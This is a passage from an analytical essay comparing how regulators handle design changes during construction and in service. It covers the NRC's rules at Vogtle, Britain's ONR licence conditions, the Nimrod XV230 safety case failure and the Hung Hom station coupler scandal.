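The arrangement is quick and, on paper, protects the final decision. But the early check gives little evidence of whether the design is sound, so a complete and well-organised application for a poor design could pass. The company has good reason not to build something it expects to lose, but it could misjudge the design, as San Onofre's owner did with its steam generators.

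### The interim request that Southern Nuclear withdrew

Two weeks after the letter about the floors, Southern Nuclear asked for a way to continue work sooner. The preliminary request helps only once the company has written a full application and the NRC has accepted it. If a crew discovers halfway through a job that something does not match the approved design, writing the application may take longer than the schedule allows. Whitley (2016), in *Request for License Amendment*, proposed adding an interim amendment request that the company could file before writing the application.

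Southern Nuclear could use the new route only in what it called emergent conditions, meaning that nobody had found the problem until construction began and the crew could not rearrange the work around it. The company would then write a safety assessment showing that the change caused no material decrease in safety and that continued work would not make the mismatch irreversible. It would judge the effect on safety using the eight criteria from 50.59 and two more, on aircraft impact and severe accidents.

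If the NRC had no objection, it would send a letter with an expiry date. The company would have to file the preliminary request and the full application before that date or stop the work. If it filed on time, it could continue the work until the NRC decided on the preliminary request. A favourable answer at one stage would not commit the NRC at the next, and the company would still have to restore the approved design if the NRC denied the full application.

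The condition on irreversibility is the most useful part of the proposal because it fills a gap in the eight criteria that San Onofre exposed. At Vogtle's basemat, it would probably have let crews keep placing steel, which they could still move, but stopped them before the pour. The safety condition is weaker. According to the NRC's *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc.; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant* (2018), the company intended the interim request for cases with too little time for a detailed safety analysis to support an application. The company would therefore have had to conclude that a change was harmless before doing the analysis that would normally support that conclusion. The NRC might have caught a bad judgement, but it would have had even less to read than under the preliminary request.

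Southern Nuclear wanted approval by November 2016. The NRC invited requests for a hearing in October, and the company sent supplementary information in January 2017. The company then withdrew the application. The NRC announced the withdrawal in March 2018 without giving a reason.

In December 2017 the company had asked the NRC to let it screen its own Tier 2-star changes, with extra criteria to identify those that still needed approval. The NRC agreed in September 2018. This may have been a better solution for the company, because needing fewer amendments would leave it with less use for a faster way to start work without one. This explanation is a guess based on the dates.

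In October 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, made a broader request, asking the NRC to clarify when owners could begin building to a changed design. The NRC decided that more flexibility was justified, while recognising that it might reduce regulatory stability. The 45-day limit in the 2026 rulebook reflects the same thinking. The section that sets the limit, the NRC's *Amendments during construction* (2026), contains no condition on emergencies or irreversibility. On this point the rule is looser than the proposal Southern Nuclear withdrew, since an owner could pour a foundation before the NRC had seen any application.

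### The opponents' objection

In November 2015 the Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League (2015), a regional campaign group with a chapter of residents near the plant, objected to two requests about concrete walls inside the containment buildings of Units 3 and 4. Southern Nuclear wanted to let the thickness of four walls vary by 1⅝ inches either way instead of 1 inch. Some of these walls shield people from radiation. A wall nominally 36 inches thick could then be as thin as 34⅜ inches.

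The group complained that the preliminary request would allow the change before the public had finished commenting and before the NRC had reviewed it thoroughly. It also pointed out that the company reported the walls would keep a safety margin of about 50% on their reinforcement, but did not give the margin under the old tolerance. A reader of the application therefore could not tell whether the change would reduce the margin slightly, from 52% for example, or greatly, from 250%.

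The NRC staff come closest to a reply in their 2026 draft guide, where they argue that an unfinished plant poses no immediate nuclear danger. They compare an unfinished system with one that an operating plant has taken out of service for maintenance, and add that NRC inspectors check the construction independently in the meantime.

This is a good answer to whether anyone is in danger while the review continues, but it does not fully answer the group's objection, which was about whether comments can still make a difference. The NRC may still refuse the amendment, so formally they can, but in practice a comment that would have been enough to keep the old tolerance in 2015 might not be enough to have a finished wall removed.

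The group's own example only partly supports its objection. Southern Nuclear found the problem by surveying modules already in place, where part of one wall was outside the permitted tolerance. It was too late to comment before the work on that wall. The objection is strongest for the walls that crews had not yet built. The NRC could have treated the two separately, reviewing the existing wall as a fault and holding back the rest until comments closed.

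### Executive Order 14300 and changes that the NRC demands

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, on reforming the NRC, on 23 May 2025. Section 5(f) required the agency to set "stringent thresholds" for when it "may demand changes to reactor design once construction is underway". The concern is understandable, because a utility that has started building to an approved design can lose a great deal if the regulator then requires changes.

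At Vogtle, the NRC insisted on the basemat design it had approved rather than asking for a new one, and the owner chose to request stronger concrete. A stricter limit on NRC demands would not have affected the halt unless the NRC also lost the power to enforce the design it had certified.

The rule that the NRC proposed in July 2026 deals with both kinds of change, but it does relatively little about the changes that the NRC itself demands. The NRC can currently impose a change to certified information on any of seven grounds. The proposal would remove one of them, that the change would make plants more alike. It would also make it slightly easier for the NRC to issue orders aimed at a single plant. At present the agency must weigh the special circumstances behind such an order against any loss of safety from making the plant less standard. Under the proposal, special circumstances would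 still have to be present, but the NRC would no longer have to do this weighing.

Most of the proposal's text on construction changes is about changes that owners want, which section 5(f) does not mention. The NRC's draft guide also cites section 5(f) as the reason for its revision, although the guide deals only with changes that owners make.

### What owners could change without asking

The table shows how the proposal would alter the rules for the AP1000. The criteria in it are the ones modelled on 50.59.

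| Part of the design | What the owner needs now | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 design descriptions | An exemption | An exemption only if the change meets one of the criteria |
| Tier 1 tests and acceptance criteria | An exemption and an amendment | An amendment |
| Tier 1 site parameters, interface requirements and general provisions | An exemption | An exemption until the plant first reaches full power; after that, self-screening |
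| Tier 2-star | An amendment | An amendment only if the change meets one of the criteria |
| Tier 2 | An amendment only if the change meets one of the criteria | The same, but with criteria that cover more kinds of severe accident |

The NRC bases these changes mainly on its experience at Vogtle. Staff found that Southern Nuclear had sometimes needed an amendment to change details of little or no safety significance. The rules also required staff to weigh the loss of standardisation for every exemption from Tier 1, and they found that this loss had never been enough on its own to make them reject a request from Southern Nuclear. This is fairly strong evidence that weighing standardisation achieved little, but weaker evidence about the amendments as a whole, because a company that expects a review may drop its worst ideas before submitting them.

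Southern Nuclear gave mixed evidence about the burden. In September 2023 its staff told a public meeting that the existing Tier 2-star requirements were "not overly burdensome", though they wanted a similar process across the company's plants. In July 2024 the company asked the NRC to remove the Tier 1 and Tier 2-star categories from Vogtle's licence. The NRC replied that this raised policy questions for its commissioners, and the company withdrew the request. The new proposal would grant much of what Southern Nuclear had wanted.

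The change proposed in the last row of the table would make the rules stricter by closing a gap. The existing criteria for severe accidents cover only those that progress outside the reactor vessel. In the worst case, an owner could, without the NRC's approval, permanently remove a feature meant for other severe accidents.

If these rules had applied in 2012, Southern Nuclear would have screened the basemat's concrete strength itself. It would probably have concluded that it needed no amendment, since its own assessment found no harm to the slab's strength or its behaviour in an earthquake. That seems reasonable for the stronger concrete. But in July the company had been equally confident that the steel met the code, and it changed its position only after NRC inspectors had read the drawings and argued with it. Self-screening would not have caught that mistake, because the company did not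 think it was making a change that needed approval. The 45-day limit would not have helped either, since it applies only to changes that require the NRC's consent.

Looser rules on applications therefore make inspection more important, but the NRC has fewer experienced people to do it. In May 2026 Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks", and the White House's budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more jobs, according to FedScoop.

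### Starting before there is a licence

The July proposal would also let more work begin before the NRC has licensed a plant. Construction needs the NRC's prior permission, and since 2007 the NRC has defined it as all activities with a reasonable connection to radiological safety or national security. The new definition would cover only the parts of a plant whose ability to perform a safety function depends on how they are built. A basemat would presumably still count, but much of the equipment outside the nuclear buildings would not. Applicants would decide which parts the definition covers, generally with a risk model of their design.

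A second provision would go further by allowing some construction to start under a general licence once the NRC had formally accepted an application for review. A general licence is a standing permission for anyone who meets its conditions, which here would cover safety, security and environmental review. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes this as a route for certain "important component parts", aimed at companies that want to deploy advanced reactors quickly. The law allows the NRC to issue general licences for such parts if it determines in writing that doing so poses no unreasonable risk to national security.

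Starting construction under the general licence seems sensible for ordinary support systems, because the NRC can later impose requirements on how they operate. It is harder to defend for parts that matter to safety. At Vogtle, inspectors could compare the installed steel with a design that the NRC had already certified. A developer that starts under the general licence may be building from a design found only in its own application, and the NRC would be judging that design after some of the plant had been made.

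## Safety cases written before a change and after it: British nuclear sites and the Nimrod aircraft

The inspectors at Vogtle could compare the basemat's steel with a published code. British nuclear regulation relies less on such codes. The owner of a British site has to write a safety case, which argues with evidence that its plant is safe enough, and the regulator judges the argument. Railways and military aircraft have safety cases too, and some AI companies now write them for their models.

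A safety case is supposed to help somebody make a decision. Suppose an engineer wants to run a fuel pipe through a compartment that already contains a hot air duct. To claim that this is safe, she has to explain what would happen if the pipe leaked. If she has no good answer, she can move the pipe by changing a drawing. If nobody asks the question until the pipe has been in service for 20 years, the lack of a good answer means an expensive refit or taking the machine out of use, so the author of the safety case has a motive to find the existing arrangement good enough.

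Someone who writes a safety case after a change has better evidence in one respect, because the machine has a record in use. Under the Ministry of Defence's safety case procedure, evidence can include history and test results as well as analysis and judgement, and a machine that has run for 20 years has plenty of history. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod had flown for about 30 years when its makers and owners wrote its safety case, but they still failed to deal with the fire hazard that later killed 14 people.

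### Licence Conditions 20 and 22

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces a standard set of conditions on British nuclear sites. Licence Condition 22 governs changes to existing plant, and Licence Condition 20 governs changes to the design of plant under construction.

Condition 22 requires the owner to control any modification that may affect safety. According to ONR's *Licence Condition 22*, a guide for inspectors updated in April 2026, the owner must classify each modification by its safety significance, divide it into stages where appropriate, and document why it is safe. ONR can require the owner to get its consent before beginning the work or moving from one stage to the next. It can also order the owner to stop, and the owner then needs consent to resume.

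The British definition of a modification includes repairs, replacements, and changes to operations or to the safety case itself. Replacing a pump's bearings with identical ones, which US rules treat as maintenance, would apparently count as a minor modification in Britain.

The owner writes its own classification system. ONR gives its inspectors a list of features to expect, which the table summarises.

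| Category | What belongs in it | ONR's usual part |
|---|---|---|
| 1/A | Changes that could substantially raise radiological risk if someone designed or carried them out badly, or that significantly alter the principles of the safety case. One sign is a possible dose above 5 millisieverts outside the site, roughly what a person in Britain receives from natural sources in two years | Approves the change beforehand |
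| 2/B | Changes that could cause a significant but less serious increase, mostly within the site, and leave the conclusions of the safety documents standing | Hears about the change from the owner |
| 3/C | Minor changes that could not create a significant hazard even if someone got them wrong | Not normally involved |
| 4/D | Changes that could not affect nuclear safety at all | Not normally involved |

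The British system differs from the American one mainly in what the owner has to assess. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the owner assesses whether the change, as designed, would raise the risk more than minimally. ONR's inspectors expect the owner to assume that the change has gone wrong and that no safety system operates, and then to assess how bad the result could be. Under the British approach, San Onofre's new steam generators would probably have been in the top category, regardless of the result of Edison's vibration calculation.

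Some British owners may take limited credit for existing safety systems, but only for proven ones that the change clearly does not touch.

This way of classifying sends many well-designed changes to the slowest route. ONR recognises the problem. *Licence Condition 20*, its companion guide for construction, tells inspectors to look for changes placed in too high a category as well as too low, because needless scrutiny takes people away from more important changes.

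### A steam generator replacement under the British rules

Suppose the owner of a British pressurised water reactor wants to replace its steam generators. The example is invented, but the steps come from ONR's guide.

The owner's engineers begin by describing the problem and looking for relevant experience at other plants, which today would include San Onofre. They then choose a category for the change. Leaking tubes could release radioactivity outside the site, and the dose might well exceed 5 millisieverts if other safety systems are not counted, so the replacement goes into Category 1. The engineers cannot avoid this by presenting the tubes, the supports and the shell as three smaller changes, because ONR's inspectors check for such splitting.

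Next the engineers write the case for the change. It must cover the effects on the plant's existing safety case, neighbouring equipment and the people who will operate the plant. It must also claim, with evidence, that the tubes will not vibrate enough to wear through. The owner's design authority, an in-house group responsible for understanding the plant's design, reviews the case. If an outside firm designed the generators, the owner's staff must know enough to question that firm's work. Assessors independent of the project then examine the case, and the owner's nuclear safety committee considers it. After that, the case goes to ONR, and the owner's schedule must allow time for ONR's separate assessment.

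ONR can now set hold points, for example by requiring its consent before the crew cuts out the old generators and again before the reactor returns to power. Under ONR's guidance on permissions, only a formal consent releases a hold point of this type. ONR can withhold consent until it has assessed the case, whereas the NRC issued its letters of no objection at Vogtle before the detailed technical review was finished. For other steps, the owner's procedures can, if ONR agrees, provide for lighter forms of permission, such as an agreement or an acknowledgement.

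If the crew finds a support slightly out of position during installation, the owner can accept this through a concession, provided nobody planned it. If the crew wants to move a support, the owner must treat the move as a design change and amend its submission. So a builder who makes a change quietly and later reports it as a fault is breaking the rules, although an inspector would have to work out that the fault was deliberate.

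The owner should preferably update the reactor's operating limits, drawings, maintenance schedules and training before it resumes normal operation. ONR's inspectors count the changes where the work is finished but has not been formally closed out. A large number suggests wider weaknesses and also means the next engineer may plan a change from out-of-date drawings.

A mistaken vibration calculation like Edison's might still get past all these reviewers, but each could question it before the owner installed anything. The first hold point would be of much use only if it came before the new generators reached the site, while a refusal would still cost the owner little.

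### Plant under construction

Condition 20 has almost the same wording as Condition 22, but ONR applies it more loosely. During construction, the owner may submit a design change before its engineering detail is complete, because the nuclear risk begins only when radioactive material enters the plant. The submission must show that the change is mature enough to become part of the reference design. The owner must list the missing work, track it, and finish the full justification before introducing any radiological hazard. Someone with the right authority in the owner's organisation must still approve the change before the crew carries it out. ONR rarely uses its formal powers at this stage and mostly relies on the lighter powers that the owner's procedures give it.

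In effect the British rule also allows at-risk work, with a hold point before the plant becomes radioactive. Like the NRC's 45-day rule, it is weakest for foundations. The problem would be smaller if "mature enough" were a stricter test for concrete than for a pump, but the guide leaves that judgement to the owner and the inspector.

### Three changes to an aircraft

The Nimrod MR2 was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft that the RAF also used for surveillance over land. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled from a tanker aircraft on its way to a mission over Afghanistan. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor 11 minutes later. They turned towards Kandahar and declared an emergency. Their last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning, and a Harrier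 pilot flying above them then reported that the Nimrod had exploded. All 14 people on board died.

The UK government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to examine the wider causes, and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. The executive summary appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and collected in a compartment beside one of the fuel tanks, where an exposed part of a hot air duct ignited it. He considered a leaking fuel coupling the next most likely source. The crew could not reach the compartment, and it had no automatic fire suppression.

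Haddon-Cave traced the danger to design decisions at three times. In about 1969 the manufacturer fitted a duct that carried hot air across the aircraft. In about 1979 British Aerospace added a second duct to supply a cooling system, and in about 1989 it installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment. The ducts supplied the heat and the refuelling equipment made a fuel overflow more likely, so an engineer who looked at only one change could easily have missed the danger. For this sort of reason, ONR asks owners to assess the combined effects of modifications, including those on neighbouring systems.

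The permanent equipment replaced a refuelling system installed in a hurry during the Falklands War. On 13 April 1982, the Ministry of Defence asked the manufacturer how quickly it could install and prove such a system on the Nimrod. According to the Avro Heritage Museum's *Falklands Crisis 1982 (1)*, a converted aircraft flew on 27 April, connected with a tanker in flight the next day, and had its clearance by 30 April, 17 days after the request. It was the Nimrod's first refuelling system, according to Brice's (2022) account for the RAF Museum.

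The ministry had good reason not to wait for a long review during the war, and it planned to return to the work. In February 1983 a defence minister told Parliament that the RAF would have the modifications from the campaign re-engineered during major servicing, according to Hansard. The permanent refuelling equipment followed about six years later. Haddon-Cave listed this later version, not the wartime kit, among the three design flaws, so haste in 1982 is a poor explanation for the loss. The best time for a careful review was probably before the 1989 installation, when the aircraft was not needed within a fortnight. The engineers may by then have treated refuelling as something the Nimrod already did, but that is a guess.

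### The safety case of 2001 to 2005

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had already begun in April 2001. It lasted until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the Nimrod Review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, an article in the London Review of Books.

BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases, in which it had to identify and assess the hazards. It left 40% of them "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some were in both groups, including Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot ducts. For many of these hazards, BAE recommended only further work and gave little detail. Haddon-Cave found that the company gave a misleading impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how much it had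 left open.

The customer, the ministry's Nimrod project team, had put a fairly junior person in charge of the task and did not read BAE's reports carefully before signing them off. In the third phase the team judged the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was supposed to provide independent advice, but its representatives signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports.

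Haddon-Cave, by then a judge, described the process again in a speech to the nuclear industry. He said the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". He also said that none of the engineers and crews at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, had helped to write the safety case, and that very few knew it existed (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

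In November 2004 a hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, with four months of work on the safety case remaining. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call", and the authors had time to revisit H73 in light of it.

BAE later apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in its own work (*Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). Army Technology reported that Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the project team, told the inquest that the hazard assessment contained mistakes. He said that having fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw".

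### How the argument went wrong

Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork that would confirm this.

Thirty years without such a fire is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nimrods had refuelled in the air 1,000 times without a fire. If the chance of a fire were 1 in 333 each time, there would still be about a 5% chance of completing all 1,000 without one. The record would therefore rule out a risk much above 1 in 333, but not one a little below it, and nobody would accept a risk that high for a crew of 14.

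The conditions had also changed. The RAF had been refuelling Nimrods in the air only since 1982, so the first 13 years of the record gave no evidence about overflows during air-to-air refuelling. From the late 1990s it used the aircraft more intensively, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and kept postponing their retirement. Engineers could have read the fleet's fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s as a warning about fuel near hot pipes, but because none had led to disaster, people came to regard the leaks as normal.

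The Nimrod safety case relied too much on old design documents. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases for older military equipment often consisted of "archaeology", in which consultants searched decades-old documents to show that the original design had met its requirements. Such documents are weak evidence that a worn aircraft in heavier use is safe. The people who repaired the leaks could have supplied better evidence, but they were left out.

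The form of the argument made things worse. Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram that starts with a top claim, usually that the system is safe, and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. Haddon-Cave warned that an author who starts from this claim tends to look for evidence that supports it. He recommended calling the document a "Risk Case", so that the people writing it would look for hazards and describe how they were controlled.

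### Lateness or poor work?

Haddon-Cave blamed poor work. He concluded that if the people who wrote the safety case had shown proper skill and care, they would have identified and dealt with the fire hazard, and XV230 would not have been lost. If he is right, a late safety case could have saved the aircraft. The writers did list the hazard, and they could still have recommended limits on refuelling, or on the use of the ducts, until the design was fixed.

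Many safety documents written on time are also poor. Edison, for example, evaluated its steam generators before installing them. Haddon-Cave quoted evidence given to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, in which witnesses described railway safety cases with many of the faults he had found at the Ministry of Defence. Consultants wrote them with little help from staff, and auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether an accepted safety case was any good.

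Writing the safety case late still made a difference, mainly because the RAF flew its Nimrods before, during and after the writing. When a review comes before a change, an open hazard can hold up the work, which gives people who want the work to go ahead a reason to resolve it. Hazard H73 did not hold up any flights, so the team could leave it open for years and then close it with a rating. The delay also let people assume that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, which they could not have assumed about a design that had not been built.

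Poor work therefore seems to be the larger cause, with lateness making it easier to do and harder to notice. The ministry was also reorganising and cutting costs during these years, and aimed to reduce its logistics organisation's output costs by 20% in five years. This pressure might have spoiled an early safety case as well.

If lateness was only part of the problem, reviewing an old design can still be useful. But Haddon-Cave agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, that it is counterproductive to "reverse engineer" a safety case that should have accompanied the design. They thought reviewers should look for hazards in the equipment as it is now, judge whether the controls are adequate, and direct money to the worst gaps. Haddon-Cave also wanted the armed services to write their own safety cases, with a major role for front-line staff, and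 to keep them short. On his recommendation, the ministry set up a separate Military Aviation Authority in April 2010 to regulate its aircraft.

### Hinkley Point C and the case for lighter review

The strongest complaints about British prior review come from Hinkley Point C, where the French company EDF is building two reactors in Somerset to a design already used in other countries. In January 2024 Stuart Crooks, the project's managing director, said that British regulations had required 7,000 design changes, which increased the amount of steel by 35% and concrete by 25%. The number of changes the regulators required is disputed.

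Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count as a design change. ONR's guide to Condition 20 tells owners to separate genuine design changes from normal design development, in which engineers fill in detail that earlier drawings lacked. An owner and a regulator could agree on every drawing and still report very different totals. British rules also tend to set goals and let the owner choose how to meet them. If an owner meets a goal by thickening a wall when it could have moved a pipe, the two can reasonably disagree about whether regulation caused the change, because the regulator set the goal but never asked for a thicker wall.

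Whatever the right number is, it measures how much the British standard differs from the French design. It is weak evidence about when the review should happen, because if ONR had applied the same standard after construction, EDF would have faced the same objections with the concrete already in place. The figure is better evidence for accepting foreign approvals, or for leaving an approved design alone. Linklaters' *UK nuclear regulatory reform* reports that EDF expects to save 20% at Sizewell C, its next British station, by copying Hinkley Point C. The saving presumably comes from practice as well as from fewer changes.

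In 2025 the government asked a taskforce led by John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the Office of Fair Trading, to review nuclear regulation. Its task was to propose radical reforms that would improve delivery without compromising safety (Fingleton, 2025, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*). The final report, in November, contained 47 recommendations and called for a "radical reset". In the government's summary, the energy minister credited Britain with a strong safety culture but called the system "fragmented, slow, and overly cautious" (Shanks, 2026, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*).

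The UK government accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations and published its plan for carrying them out on 13 March 2026. It expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027 if Parliament passes the necessary laws in time, according to World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations*. The planned changes include a new Commission for Nuclear Regulation.

Safety cases are an early target of the effort to reduce regulatory complexity. In March 2026, senior executives from the companies that run nuclear sites promised ONR that they would simplify the structure of their safety cases, according to ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026). ONR and other regulators were working with the government on a Proportionality Action Plan, and new methods were due to be fully in use by mid-2027. ONR's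 chief inspector, Mike Finnerty, later told S&P Global that regulators urgently needed to provide more certainty and change how they operate.

Simplifying safety cases is compatible with approving changes in advance, and Nimrod is a good argument for simplifying them. Its safety case took four years and produced a large amount of paper that the people signing it had not read. A shorter document that listed the open hazards on its first page would have been harder to approve without scrutiny.

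It is less clear that ONR's role in approving changes needs to shrink. Under its guidance, Category 3 and 4 changes do not normally reach ONR, so most of the burden of minor changes must come from the owners' own procedures. Engineers have a reason to put changes in too high a category, because doing so only takes up some of their employer's time, while choosing too low a category may leave them having to explain an accident. Owners could probably save a good deal by checking their classifications more carefully, without changing ONR's power to withhold consent.

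Owners may come to treat "proportionate" as a reason to put a change in too low a category because an accident seems unlikely. ONR warns against this in its construction guide, which tells owners to assume the worst outcome when they classify a change. The Nimrod team could only have rated a potentially catastrophic fire "Tolerable" by judging it very unlikely.

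## Hung Hom Station: a changed design checked after it was built

At Hung Hom Station in Hong Kong, the engineers who had to judge a changed joint could not see its steel without breaking concrete, whereas the Nimrod's assessors could have opened a panel and looked at the hot air duct. Many of the forms that should have described the station's hidden work had never existed.

In May 2018 newspapers reported that workers had cut the ends off steel bars in the station's new extension to fake their connections. In July the government appointed a Commission of Inquiry, made up of Michael Hartmann, a former judge, and Peter Hansford, an engineering professor. They concluded in their *Final Report of Commission of Inquiry into the Construction Works* (2020) that workers had cut no more than 2% to 3% of the threaded bars, too few to threaten the structure. But they also found that the builders had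 made two design changes without government approval.

### The box and its couplers

The extension is a concrete box about 430 metres long, set into the ground. Its long sides are diaphragm walls, which crews cast in the ground before digging out the soil between them. Two slabs span the more than 20 metres between the walls and carry the tracks. The upper slab is typically 3 metres thick and the lower one 2 metres. Crews cast the upper slab first, then dug out the soil beneath it and cast the lower one.

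Concrete is weak in tension, so steel bars inside it carry the pulling forces. At Hung Hom, the bars in the slabs had to connect with bars in walls already cast. The designers specified couplers, which are threaded sleeves set into the face of the wall. A worker could screw a bar into a clean, straight coupler in about 30 seconds, but a damaged or crooked one took much longer. Once the work was finished, an inspector could not tell by eye whether a worker had cut a bar's thread short before inserting it.

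### Who had to agree to a change

MTR Corporation, the railway operator, managed the project for the government, which paid for the line and would own it. MTR was exempt from some of the procedures in Hong Kong's Buildings Ordinance, including the usual application for approval of building plans. Instead, it submitted its designs to the Buildings Department for acceptance, and its agreement with the government required it to manage the work to a standard no lower than the Ordinance's. A change to the accepted design therefore still needed prior approval, but this relied on MTR's staff to recognise the change and report it.

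The government supervised MTR through an approach that became known as "check the checker". It paid a consultant, PYPUN, about HK$180 million to monitor cost, schedule and public safety, but the contract excluded site supervision and checks of the detailed design. PYPUN also had to give notice before visiting the site, even for what it called surprise checks.

Under its contract, the main contractor, Leighton, shared any savings or overruns against a target cost. The engineering firm Atkins designed the walls and slabs for MTR and also advised Leighton. It set up two teams to avoid a conflict of interest, but the same people led both.

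### Two changes at the top of the wall

The first change came in about July 2013. The accepted design had U-shaped bars across the top of the east wall, but Leighton and its subcontractor needed space there for the pipe used to pour the concrete. They proposed leaving the bars out, and MTR's construction team and both Atkins teams agreed. MTR's design team, which prepared the submissions to the Buildings Department, learned of this only in about January 2015, and the department in about April. In May the department demanded a full explanation.

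One of several remedies Atkins proposed was to break down the top of the wall and run continuous bars through it, so that the joint would no longer need couplers. Atkins first intended this for only two panels of the wall. By early June 2015 it had switched to a remedy that left the wall intact, and MTR put the new remedy in the design report it sent to the department in July. But Atkins had left the earlier remedy in a separate report on temporary works, so the two reports described different joints.

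Crews were meanwhile having trouble with the couplers at the top of the wall, and MTR's construction team and Leighton chose to break that part down. In 66 of the 76 panels along this stretch, crews removed the top 450 to 500 millimetres, ran reinforcing bars through, and cast the slab and the top of the wall in one piece. The other ten panels kept their couplers because culverts, air ducts or similar obstacles were in the way.

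Leighton and MTR's construction team maintained that the change was minor and needed no prior acceptance. But the construction team seems to have believed that the design team would get the department's approval. The design team first heard of the change in about July 2018, nearly two years after crews had finished pouring the upper slab. Unlike the at-risk work at Vogtle, this work went ahead without an application for approval or a promise to undo it if approval was refused.

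Structural engineers later considered the new joint better than the original because it had more steel and fewer couplers that a worker could connect badly. The department would quite possibly have accepted it. Asking would also have taken little effort, because the department was already considering a revised joint that summer. Steve Rowsell, the inquiry's expert on project management, described the site's position as "build and design (rather than design and build)".

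### Checklists for couplers that did not exist

On 15 June 2018 MTR sent the government a report meant to reassure the public. It gave the number of couplers joining the upper slab to the walls as about 23,500 and cited inspection records that showed no problems. That number came from the accepted design. Crews had removed many of those couplers when they broke down the wall, and the people who wrote the report probably did not know this.

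The supporting records were worse. MTR staff had compiled a spreadsheet from site photographs and other secondary information, which somebody apparently turned into individual checklists. Staff signed these and backdated them by more than a year, to February 2017. Each form had a note at the foot marking it as retrospective, but the forms recorded couplers as properly installed in places that had none. Leighton made similar checklists without the note, attached them to inspection forms and gave them to government officials. MTR's former projects director, Philco Wong, told the inquiry that nobody should ever do anything like that.

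A false checklist is worse than a missing one, because a reviewer who finds no checklist knows she has to check the work herself. These checklists were easy to discredit once the design change came out, because they recorded inspections of couplers that were not there. If the couplers had been there but workers had screwed the bars in badly, the same forms might have been accepted as evidence.

### Opening up the concrete

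In December 2018 MTR proposed breaking into the slabs to find out what was there, and the government agreed. A task force first opened 24 places where the upper slab met the walls, compared them with Leighton's drawings of the structure as built, and found the drawings wrong at eight of the 24.

The task force then opened randomly chosen places in both slabs and measured with an ultrasonic probe how far the bars went into their couplers. A connection passed if no more than two threads showed outside the coupler and at least 40 millimetres of the bar was inside. The probe could be off by 3 millimetres, so the task force accepted readings of 37 millimetres or more. Of the 183 connections with valid readings, 48 (about 26%) failed. Workers had cut or failed to install the bars in only ten of these. In the other 38, the bars were in their couplers but not far enough.

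Random sampling could show roughly how common bad connections were, but not where the rest were. An inspector who found a loose bar before the concrete was poured could have told the worker to tighten it. The task force instead had to assume the whole slab was weaker. It also used a 95% confidence level to allow for sampling error, which raised the assumed loss of strength to 36.6% in the upper slab and 33.2% in the lower.

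This was a cautious assumption, because the task force treated a partly screwed-in bar as carrying no load. Three of the four structural engineers who testified in 2020 thought seven engaged threads, or about 32 millimetres, gave enough strength. Arup, an engineering firm whose calculations MTR's expert relied on, put the pass rate for an ordinary connection at 88%, which implies a loss of only 12%. The fourth engineer, James Lau, would count only bars screwed in until they touched inside the coupler. He did not doubt the strength of the others, but thought they might stretch slightly under load and let small cracks form.

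A worker could follow the coupler supplier's instructions and still make a connection that failed Lau's standard. The instructions allowed two threads to show, and experts demonstrated to the inquiry that a bar installed this way might not touch its neighbour. No one raised this during construction, and it came up only when engineers argued over whether partly connected bars were good enough.

### What happened where records were missing

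On 30 January 2019, a day after the inquiry's first round of hearings ended, the government announced that many inspection forms were missing for other parts of the same contract, the approach tunnels and the sidings where trains park. Leighton was supposed to submit a form each time work reached a hold point, such as when the steel was complete or just before the pour. Both companies signed it after a satisfactory inspection. Of the 1,479 forms required for steel and pre-pour inspections in these areas, the companies could produce only 715.

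Leighton's engineers found the forms slow to prepare, so they arranged inspections by telephone or WhatsApp and promised to send the paperwork later. MTR's staff went along with this, apparently to be helpful and keep the work moving. Hold points are effective only if inspectors are willing to delay the work. Leighton's project director told the inquiry that the company would have assigned more people to the forms if MTR had refused to inspect without them.

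MTR used photographs, site diaries and messages to show that nearly all the required inspections in the tunnels had taken place, but it could not do the same for the sidings. Such records are better evidence that work was done than that it was done well. For example, photographs of the station's slabs clearly showed shear links, the vertical bars that tie the top and bottom layers of steel together, but when the task force opened up the concrete, it could not find properly installed links in some places. Hartmann and Hansford could not be certain that the photographs showed those places.

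The table shows how the reviewers treated different parts of the works.

| Part of the works | Evidence available | How the reviewers treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Diaphragm walls | Satisfactory inspection records, including detailed coupler logs | Accepted without opening any |
| Couplers in the upper slab | 90 valid samples | 36.6% weaker |
| Couplers in the lower slab | 93 valid samples | 33.2% weaker |
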